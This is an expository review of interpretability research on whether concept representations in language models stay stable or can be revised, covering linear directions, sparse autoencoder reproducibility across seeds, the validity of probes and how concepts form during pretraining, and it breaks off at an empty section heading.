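# Stability and revisability of concept representations in language models

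## What is a concept inside a language model, and what would make it stable?

Concept representations are the patterns in a language model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as "Monday", "bird" or "true" and help determine how the model uses those concepts. They form while the model, a neural network, learns to predict how text continues, and researchers find them afterwards by examining the numbers the network computes. Some researchers now use them to monitor models or steer their behaviour. These uses assume that a pattern that represented "true" when someone found it will still represent "true" in the next conversation and after the developer next updates the model. A representation is stable if it stays the same in a specified respect under a specified change. It is revisable if it can change when evidence, a definition or further training requires it.

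This literature uses the word "concept" loosely. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) use it to mean a human-intelligible description of a pattern or property that a model has learned to represent. Their examples include words that start with "anti-" and the names of capital cities. People supply the label, and the pattern may not have the same boundaries as the human concept.

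### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's list on its own. Both blocks add their output to the list instead of replacing it, so at any layer the list is a running total of what the earlier blocks contributed (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). An activation is this list at one layer for one token. It usually has thousands of entries, and we can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Because attention mixes in information from the surrounding words, "Monday" in a court summons and "Monday" in a pop song end up at different points.

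A concept usually can't be found in a single neuron, one of the intermediate numbers inside a feed-forward block, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Feldhus and Kopf recount how Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model, and then had a language model predict each neuron's activity from the description alone. The predictions scored 0.8 or better, on a scale from 0 to 1, for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons. Poor descriptions may account for some of the low scores, but the usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

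### Directions, dictionaries and shapes

If concepts are spread over many neurons, the simplest picture is that each one is a direction in activation space along which the concept varies, for example from "false" to "true". To find the direction, researchers take the average activation on examples that have the property and subtract the average on examples that lack it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) computes its directions for "valid" and "plausible" this way. On the standard reading, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) summarises, the strength of a concept in a new activation is the length of the activation's projection onto the concept's direction. The claim that models work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*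 (2026) separates a weak form of it (some concepts are approximately directions) from a strong one (all or nearly all are).

"The direction of a concept" is ambiguous, however. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the representation vector, which a concept contributes to the activation when it is present, from the probe vector, which recovers the concept's strength. Suppose "cat" contributes (1, 0) and "happy" contributes (1, 1). A text with cat-strength 2 and happy-strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). Multiplying this entry by entry with (1, 0) and adding the results gives 5, a mixture of the two concepts. Using (1, −1) instead gives 2, the correct cat-strength, because (1, −1) is at right angles to the vector for "happy". They also prove that, for a fixed number of concepts active at once, the number that linear probes can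 recover grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even a fairly strict version of the hypothesis therefore leaves room for superposition.

A dictionary collects many such directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares it to a vocabulary in which the directions are words and an activation is a situation that a few words can describe. To build one, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network attached to a frozen model. It converts each activation into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all zero, then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each dictionary item, or feature, by its strength and adding the results. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and it keeps the list sparse by also penalising the total of the strengths. Zhang and colleagues write that a dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as an activation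 has numbers.

Dictionary features are attractive because people don't have to choose which concepts to look for beforehand. They name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. But the method has considerable drawbacks. Some features never switch on, broad ones can crowd out specific ones, and running it again with a different random seed can produce different features. *From Stories to Features* (2026) notes that for a concept that can be named in advance, the plain difference of averages can do better than dictionary features at both detection and steering.

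Other concepts do not fit on a line. If the seven weekdays were placed on one, Sunday would be as far as possible from Monday, even though the two days are adjacent. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, therefore defines a concept as a space of values, such as a line for time, a solid for colour, or, in the simplest case, just "present" and "absent". The concept's representation is a copy of that space, perhaps bent, inside the activation space. In the best-known case, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, clustered the features of sparse autoencoders and found the days and the months arranged in calendar order around circles, in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They count such a shape as one feature only if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are independent or that never occur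 together. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, do not require a regular shape. They treat a concept as the cloud of points formed by one word's activations across 100 sentences from Wikipedia.

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in equal steps around the weekday circle at an early layer and measured the effect further on in the model. The output barely changed near each day but changed abruptly between days. They then tested whether positions between days encode anything, such as time of day, since Engels and colleagues had found that "early" and "late" shift a weekday towards its neighbours. That shift is at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart,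 and phrases such as "very rainy" cause shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. This evidence suggests that the model has seven separate weekday states that happen to be arranged in a circle. But the test covers a concept with only seven values, and the result might well be different for colour.

The pictures also overlap. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder can capture a curved shape either with a compact group of features that together span it or with many features that each cover one patch. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods of finding a concept, on six concepts and four models. It sampled points from each recovered shape and checked whether they made the model write about the concept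 in its full variety. Flat regions of several dimensions did better than single directions, mostly because a flat region need not pass through the origin. No method did consistently better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

### Finding a pattern and showing that it matters

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to labelled activations to detect whether a concept is present. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about the concept. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. One such intervention, steering, adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes as expected. Another is activation patching, which, in the version that *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes, uses two inputs that differ in one controlled way. The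 researcher copies an activation from the first run into the second, and if the output then follows the first input, the copied activation carried the information responsible for the change.

The circles show why both kinds of test are necessary, since finding a shape with a probe does not establish how the model computes its answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". A probe finds the circle of months at the word "August", but at layer 18 the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, apparently without turning the circle by six places, and only later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers patched the activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and patching in the other direction often produced "14". Engels and colleagues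 had concluded from their own interventions, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, that the circles are the unit of computation in such tasks. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, since August has to enter the sum somehow and an intervention on its circle would change the answer on either account.

### Concepts and beliefs

The concept of a bird determines what counts as a bird. The belief that penguins are birds uses that concept. "Belief" here means only that the model treats a statement as true. Experiments often test beliefs to learn about concepts, because researchers can't query a network directly for the boundary of a category. They have to infer the boundary from how the model classifies individual cases.

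Inferring a model's concepts from its answers can lead to mistakes. A model that denies that penguins are birds may have a concept of "bird" that requires flight, or it may have a good concept of "bird" but be mistaken about what penguins are. Describing the animal in the question, including its feathers, helps to distinguish these cases.

The direction found for "true" may also depend on whether examples are labelled by the facts or by the model's own judgments. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a factuality direction by giving a model questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", once with each answer. They balanced the questions so that "yes" was right as often as "no", then fitted a classifier to the activations at the answer word, with labels based on the facts.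 *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* uses the model's own verdicts as labels, because it studies what the model takes to be valid. When a model is mistaken, the two procedures put the same example in opposite classes.

### Five senses of stability

"The concept stayed the same" can mean at least five things:

- Same direction: the line along which the concept varies keeps its orientation. The usual check is whether an old probe still works, though it can also fail because some other concept has moved into its way, as "happy" could in the example above.
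- Same relations: the concept keeps its distances to other concepts, wherever the whole arrangement has gone. Representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by their patterns of distances between items, measures this.
- Still decodable: a fresh probe, fitted after the change, can tell whether the concept is present.
- Same causal role: steering or patching the representation has the same effects on behaviour as before.
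- Same verdicts: the model sorts cases as it did, including borderline cases, to which the category neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

A concept's direction can change while its relations and decodability stay the same. If true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), the probe (1, 0) scores them 1 and −1. Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees moves the classes to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the old probe then scores both 0. The distance between the classes is still 2, and a new probe, (0, 1), scores them 1 and −1 again.

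Whether the causal role and verdicts stay the same depends on the next layer. If its weights have been rotated along with the space, the model's output is exactly the same as before. If they have not, a next layer that relied on the first coordinate now receives 0 for both true and false statements.

Whether the rotated concept counts as "the same" is therefore partly a choice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share axes, so Hu and colleagues compare them with a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale. But ignoring the rotation would be a serious mistake for a safety team whose monitor is the old probe.

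### Where change comes from

A concept's representation can change during the first training run, which researchers follow through checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive moments. Early in the run, the model may have little or no representation of the concept. Later retraining, whether a broad update or an edit to a single fact, can also change representations, including ones that nobody meant to change.

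Context changes activations while the weights stay fixed. Gupta and colleagues found that in ordinary web text, the activations for one weekday scatter by 0.65 of the weekday circle's radius, while neighbouring days are 0.90 radii apart. When they swapped the day in each excerpt for each of the other six and subtracted the shift that all seven shared, the scatter fell to 0.23. Most of the movement was therefore a shift of all seven days together, which preserved their positions relative to one another. Context can also change how representations relate to each other. Over a conversation, true and false answers on its topic can swap positions along a factuality direction.

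The last source is the measurement itself. Measuring at another layer, with other prompts or with another dictionary can give a different result even when the model hasn't changed. For example, Wurgaft and colleagues had steered around the weekday circle near the end of the network and seen behaviour change smoothly, which looked like evidence for a continuous ring. On the same prompts, steering at layer 2 made behaviour change in steps.

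### How much stability is desirable?

Ideally, a language model's concepts would change in response to evidence and legitimate definitions, but not in response to mere insistence. Most useful categories work for ordinary cases but have unsettled boundaries that are open to revision. If a model's concept of "planet" were formed on texts from before 2006 and then frozen, the model would go on counting Pluto as a planet. A model with frozen concepts also could not follow a contract that defines "day" as a working day. But if concepts changed with every prompt, a user could get the model to stop classifying bleach as poisonous by insisting that it is a seasoning.

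Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts can be both stable and flexible because their relations to one another stay consistent while context changes each concept in its own way. This fits much of how concepts shift from one sentence to the next, but it does not explain revision. Reclassifying Pluto as a non-planet changes its relations to the planets, so a model that kept all relations between its concepts fixed could not make this revision.

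## Can a model's concepts be measured reliably enough to show a change?

Suppose a researcher trains one sparse autoencoder on the old version of a model and another on an updated version, and only 40% of the features in the first have a close counterpart in the second. This is evidence that the update reorganised the model's concepts only if two autoencoders both trained on the old version match better than that.

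Showing that a model's concepts have changed requires knowing how much two measurements of the same unchanged model disagree. Researchers have studied this disagreement most closely for sparse autoencoders, whose features depend on the random seed used to initialize the autoencoder's weights.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

The standard test has four steps:

1. Train two sparse autoencoders on the same activations with the same settings, so that only the random seed differs.
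2. Compute the cosine similarity between every feature in the first dictionary and every feature in the second. It is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Pair the features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds this pairing.
4. Count the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

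The third step is necessary because features have no fixed order. Feature 12 in one dictionary may be feature 9,000 in the other, and two dictionaries that differ only in the order of their features are equivalent.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a stricter count in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder direction, which it contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. They paired features between autoencoders twice, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this count, 42% of features were shared with 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 30% with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

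Adding runs slowly reduced the share of features that appeared in only one dictionary, but it was still about 35% across nine seeds on Pythia-160M. The overlap between dictionaries fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. Not all of the unshared features were noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1). The feature matched to it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same feature.

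### The mean correlation score

A count treats a similarity of 0.69 as a complete failure and 0.71 as a complete success. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed an average instead, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries A and A′ with d features each, it is

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/d) × the maximum, over all one-to-one pairings, of the sum of |cos(a, a′)| over the pairs.

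Because the score uses absolute values, exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, length and sign of their features. If three pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, the score is 0.68, while the count is two out of three.

Song and colleagues reached an average similarity of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M with TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features for each activation and set the rest to zero. This is hardly comparable to the 42% figure, which is the share of features that passed a strict test. Song and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, used a dictionary half as large, and chose the training settings that gave the highest score.

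Similarity also varied widely around the average. Features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. A rare concept will therefore tend to look less stable than a common one, even if the model represents both equally well.

Dictionaries can also score low on agreement with each other when each is largely correct. Song and colleagues made artificial data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries with room for 160. The dictionaries matched the true features with a score of 0.95 but matched each other with a score of only 0.77, because the surplus features could differ between dictionaries.

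Some papers use "MCC" for a different quantity. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) pairs features by direction but then correlates their strengths across many inputs. Its method calculates the best strengths for each activation separately instead of using one fixed encoder. Its dictionaries scored an average of 0.84 on directions and 0.78 on strengths across two vision models and two small language models. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives a three-variable example in which a score based on correlated strengths depends on how the underlying variables correlate with one another. A different set of test texts could therefore change such a score even if the model stayed the same.

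### Different features in the same space

Two dictionaries can fail the matching test completely and still describe the same space. Let the first contain the standard axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let the second contain

- (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)
- (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)
- (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

These rows all have length 1 and are at right angles. The cosine similarity between a row and an axis is the corresponding entry of the row, so it is at most 2/3, or 0.67. The best pairing matches each row to a different axis with a similarity of 0.67, so the PW-MCC is 0.67 and no features count as shared. Yet either dictionary can rebuild any point in the space exactly. For example, the activation (1, 1, 1) is the sum of all three items in either dictionary.

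Sparsity is supposed to break such ties. The activation (1, 0, 0) needs one item from the first dictionary but all three from the second, one of them with a negative strength, which sparse autoencoders normally don't allow. Training should therefore favour the axes if most activations lie along them, but the result can depend on the random seed if the activations have no preferred directions within the space.

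A different score, R², would be 1 in the example, showing the agreement. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) contrasts the MCC, which tests whether two sets of strengths match after reordering, with R², which can test whether a linear formula predicts one set from the other.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs in GPT-2 that individual features can vary between training runs while the region they span recurs. They trained 96 autoencoders and checked whether each feature in one of them had a match, defined as a similarity of at least 0.7, in each of the other 95. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. These unstable features pointed in different directions each time, but the main directions of one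 run's unstable features accounted well for those of other runs. The region they span is large, however, with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole activation space, so some of this overlap would occur by chance.

To test whether a shared region could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and another 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared region can therefore cause instability, although the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

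Deleting stable features made the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's next-token predictions considerably worse, while deleting four times as many unstable features, to compensate for their being active less often, had little effect. Many unstable features responded to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. For most purposes, then, researchers comparing two models can concentrate on the features that recur. But features with a small average effect on ordinary text could still have a large effect on a few unusual texts, and some safety-relevant concepts may appear only in those texts.

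### Sparsity, training length and the size of the dictionary

How closely features match between two training seeds depends heavily on how the autoencoders are built. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M with three seeds at each of three sparsity levels, and counted a feature as stable if it had a close match in both other runs. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and 3% when 256 could. At the last setting most features never became active, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

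Longer training generally makes features more stable across runs. In the setting with 64 active features, Lim and colleagues left out features that were rarely active or matched in only one of the other runs. Of the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, so more training does not eliminate instability.

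Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised large weights in the autoencoder. On Pythia-70M, the proportion of live features that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty left about 90% of the features dead. With 40 features active at once, only 1,699 of 16,384 stayed live, so the number of shared features rose much less than the proportion did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the gain comes from a better dictionary size, but they did not run a comparison with a small dictionary trained without the penalty.

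The surviving features also seemed better for steering, with a success rate of 13.0%, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. But this comparison includes only features for which a language model could produce a valid description. It could do so for all 300 features sampled without the penalty, but for only 185 of the 300 sampled with it. If we count the other 115 as failures, the rate with the penalty falls to 8%.

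Both studies used activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Without the penalty, Jedryszek and Crook found that fewer than 10% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found 64% at their best setting. Their dictionaries differed in size and training recipe. There is no single figure for how reproducible Pythia-70M's features are, and a baseline from one recipe can't be used to judge a comparison made with another.

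Training many autoencoders to get a baseline takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tested whether one run is enough to predict which features are stable. They gave a classifier six statistics for each feature, such as how often it is active and how much it contributes to the rebuilt activations. The classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone and 50% for guessing.

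The best single predictor of a feature's stability was crowding, the feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different directions. Crowded features don't seem to match only because some direction is always nearby, since matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches were not.

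All of these runs used the training data in the same order, as did those of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues. Sharing an order probably makes runs with different seeds easier to match, so independent measurements may disagree more than these results suggest.

### Are features the model's real units?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space, not a list of the features that the model truly uses. If so, a feature can be missing from the dictionary of a model's later version even though the model has lost nothing, because the second dictionary may divide the same space differently.

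Song and colleagues reply that the low agreement comes largely from poor choices of architecture and training. They rely on a theorem that any two dictionaries that rebuild the data perfectly must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their items, under three conditions. Each activation must combine at most k items, two different combinations of k items must never produce the same activation, and the data must be varied enough.

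The theorem is correct, but real activations may not meet its conditions. The plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data violates them, because 20 features in two dimensions can add up to the same activation in many ways. Curved concepts, such as the circle of weekdays, cause a similar difficulty. Bhalla and colleagues argue that several different groups of features can capture the same shape.

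Some evidence suggests that features that recur across training runs are closer to the true features. In artificial data with known features, *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a correlation of 0.625 between a feature's similarity to its counterpart in a second autoencoder and its similarity to a true feature. Choi and colleagues compared whole dictionaries across many artificial settings and found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across seeds and recovery of the true features. They caution that agreement doesn't prove recovery. Every run has the same design, so they could all repeat the same mistake.

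Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Testing reproducibility therefore revealed a problem that the description scores would have missed. However, more reproducible features can explain less of the model's activations. An older design, which penalises the total strength of the features instead of keeping only the k strongest, left only 0.3% of features unstable but explained 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

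Features that recur in nearly every run seem to be good candidates for units of the model, while many of the others are probably one of several ways to divide a shared region. For these unstable features, comparing the regions makes more sense than comparing the individual features.

### What a probe measures

Probes avoid the matching problem because the researcher chooses the concept beforehand. But a probe can track something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure.

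Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why accuracy can't settle this. Suppose one probe gives a restaurant review 1 point for good service and nothing else. Another gives 1 point for good service and half a point for good food. The second probe's scores are:

| Service | Food | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1.5 |
| good | bad | 1 |
| bad | good | 0.5 |
| bad | bad | 0 |

Every review with good service still scores higher than every review with bad service, so both probes separate the classes perfectly. But the second probe's score changes when only the food changes. If an update altered only how a model represents food, this probe would show a change in the model's concept of service.

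Klein found that real probes behave like this. He trained many probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using reviews in which the verdicts on food and service agreed 90% of the time. He then tested the probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best on reviews in which people had rewritten only the remarks about food. In Qwen, the average "service" score moved by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe. When only the person's gender changed in a biography, the scores from probes that distinguish surgeons from nurses moved by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two professions. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether its score would shift when a different concept changed.

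The training examples caused most of the systematic effect. In ordinary product reviews, writing in the first person is unrelated to whether the review is negative. When Klein selected training reviews in which the two usually coincided, the probes for negative sentiment also responded to first-person writing. Training on balanced examples removed most of the systematic effect, but rewriting the food remarks still typically moved individual service scores in Qwen by about a quarter of the gap. These results depend on the edits changing only what they were meant to change, and Klein used language models to write most of the edits and to check them.

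Probes can also succeed by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that assigns random labels to words. If a probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy is not good evidence that the model represents the concept.

### Controls for a test of stability

A researcher using dictionaries should train several on each version of the model, with the same recipe but different seeds. Suppose two dictionaries of the old version share 42% of their features, two of the new version share 44%, and an old and a new one share 41%. The update then had little or no detectable effect on the features. If the old and new dictionaries shared only 20%, differences between seeds would probably not explain the gap. A researcher could also use a crosscoder, a single dictionary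 trained on several versions at once, which avoids pairing features afterwards but still needs repeated seeds.

To test whether retraining has changed a concept, a researcher needs both the original probe, kept frozen, and a new probe trained on the retrained model, because the original can fail while the concept is still decodable. Lim and colleagues' classifier illustrates how this can happen, although it predicts whether features are stable, not whether a concept is present. Trained on Pythia-70M and applied unchanged to GPT-2, it ranked features correctly only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Rescaling its inputs to GPT-2's range raised this to 77%, close to the 82% reached by a classifier trained on GPT-2 itself, so most of the failure came from a difference in scale.

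Matched neutral items show how much movement occurs when nothing relevant has changed. When Klein replaced neutral words in his texts with synonyms, the typical score moved by only 1% to 6% of the gap between classes, so editing alone did not explain the much larger effect of the food edits. In a study of whether a prompt changes a model's concept of "bird", the neutral items could be other nouns in the same kind of sentence. They should be about as common as "bird", because the measured stability of features depends strongly on frequency. If "bird" and these nouns all move together, as the weekdays mostly did in ordinary web text, the movement is not specific to birds.

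None of these controls shows that the model uses what the researcher has measured. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared the parts of a model that drive a probe's score with those that drive the model's output. Removing parts identified as driving only the probe's score mostly left the output unchanged, while removing parts identified as driving only the output usually changed it but barely affected the score. A probe's score could therefore change substantially after an update while the model's behaviour stayed the same.

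*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested the causal effects of matched features in image models, not language models. Li removed a feature from the activations and recorded the change in the output, then did the same with its partner from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners. Li also kept every feature's decoder direction but changed which parts of an image activated it. Every pair then had a cosine similarity of exactly 1, but none passed.

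## How do concepts form during training?

Language models form concepts during pretraining because concepts help them predict the next token, although the training objective doesn't specify any concepts. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows, which lowers the loss, defined as the negative logarithm of that probability.

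Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar activations, and clusters of these words start to resemble categories. "Robin" and "sparrow", for example, both tend to occur near "nest", "sang" and "flew", so the model needs to make similar predictions after them. The easiest way to do this is to give the two words similar activations, because the model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a fixed list of numbers for that token. The model also has less to learn this way, since what it learns about nests from sentences about robins carries over to sparrows.

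Concepts can form with very simple training. Word2Vec and GloVe, two methods from the 2010s, give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur around it. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 1,049 everyday items, such as "chair" and "robin", into groups based on each model's representations. The groups from Word2Vec and GloVe matched human categories about as well as those from each modern language model's best layer.

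### Why would a model represent truth?

Probes can find a direction in a model's representations that separates true statements from false ones, even when the sentences are as similar as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome". Similarity of context doesn't obviously explain this direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that distinguishing true statements from false ones helps a model predict what comes next, because true statements tend to appear with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. For example, if a text has just claimed that the moon landing was a hoax, "and that the Earth is" is more likely to be followed by "flat".

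They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were false. Among pairs of events from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. This is weak support, because labels of this kind usually record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would therefore count as a false event, and the clustering may only show that some articles contain many negations.

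The stronger evidence comes from an artificial language. Each text consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell whether the first pair is true knows whether to rely on its memory for the second. With a very large number of attributes, this knowledge lowers the loss on the last token by

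H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is the model's uncertainty about whether the text is true. It is 1 bit when half the texts are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on texts of which 99% were true. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised almost all the correct attributes, and it predicted them confidently even when the first subject-attribute pair in a text was false. A probe could separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident in its memorised answer after a false pair, which suggests that it was using the distinction. The direction separating true texts from false ones still appeared when 99.9% of texts were true, but not when all of them were.

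Their analysis also explains why a straight line can separate the two classes. In the simplest version of the model, the attribute it remembers and the attribute it sees cancel out if they match and leave a remainder if they don't. The remainder can point in many directions, so it doesn't put all false statements on one side. Normalisation, a standard step that rescales every activation to the same length, solves this. Suppose the first number in an activation is the support for the model's next answer and the second is the remainder:

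- A true text is at (1, 0), and two false ones are at (1, 3) and (1, −3). The true text lies exactly between the false ones, so no line can separate them.
- Dividing each activation by its length leaves the true text at (1, 0) but moves the false ones to (0.32, 0.95) and (0.32, −0.95). Any activation whose first number is above, say, 0.6 is now true.

Normalisation also reduces the support for the next answer from 1 to 0.32 after a false statement, which lowers the loss. In the trained one-layer model, probes applied before normalisation also did no better than chance at detecting truth.

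Small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary factual sentences followed the same order, with memorisation first and truth later. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences instead of two true ones before a question made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. Steering from "false" towards "true" tended to make the correct answer more likely again. The account predicts both results, but a model that imitates errors in its prompt for some other reason could behave the same way.

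Ravfogel and colleagues present the mechanism as one way a truth direction can form, and probably not the only one. An older explanation is that models link truth to style, because accurate statements often come in encyclopedic prose. The artificial texts have no style, so a truth direction can form without such clues. But the researchers trained the small transformers on one kind of fact at a time, which leaves open why a single direction would cover both arithmetic and geography. In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is also only the one that most often accompanies a subject. On this account, a model would represent a misconception as true if it were common enough in the training data.

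### How does a crosscoder follow a feature?

To see when concepts appear in a real model, researchers can train a crosscoder, a shared dictionary of features, on several of the model's checkpoints. For each token, the crosscoder takes in the activations from every checkpoint and computes a single list of feature strengths. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which reconstructs that checkpoint's activation from this list. A feature has one strength for each token but a separate decoder vector at each checkpoint. Training penalises the strength multiplied by the vector's length, so the length shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activation. Lengths of 0, 0.8 and 1 at three successive checkpoints mean that the feature appeared. Lengths of 1, 1 and 1 mean that it persisted, and lengths of 1, 0.4 and 0 mean that it vanished. The angle between a feature's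 vectors at two checkpoints shows how far it rotated.

A feature that persists across checkpoints is poor evidence that the concept's boundary stayed the same, because a crosscoder gives each feature a single activation strength per input, shared by all checkpoints. Suppose a model's concept of "bird" excluded penguins at first and included them later. One feature couldn't respond to penguins at only the later checkpoints, so the crosscoder would need a second feature or would reconstruct some activations badly.

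Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were already present in the random starting weights and gradually faded during training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. The loss had already fallen rapidly by then, but the model had mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which.

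Simpler features generally came first. Features that respond to the previous token emerged between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But among 100 features that a language model rated for complexity, the correlation between complexity and the time of peak strength was 0.31, so complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports thresholds in training time and model size at which features emerge.

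### What changes after accuracy levels off?

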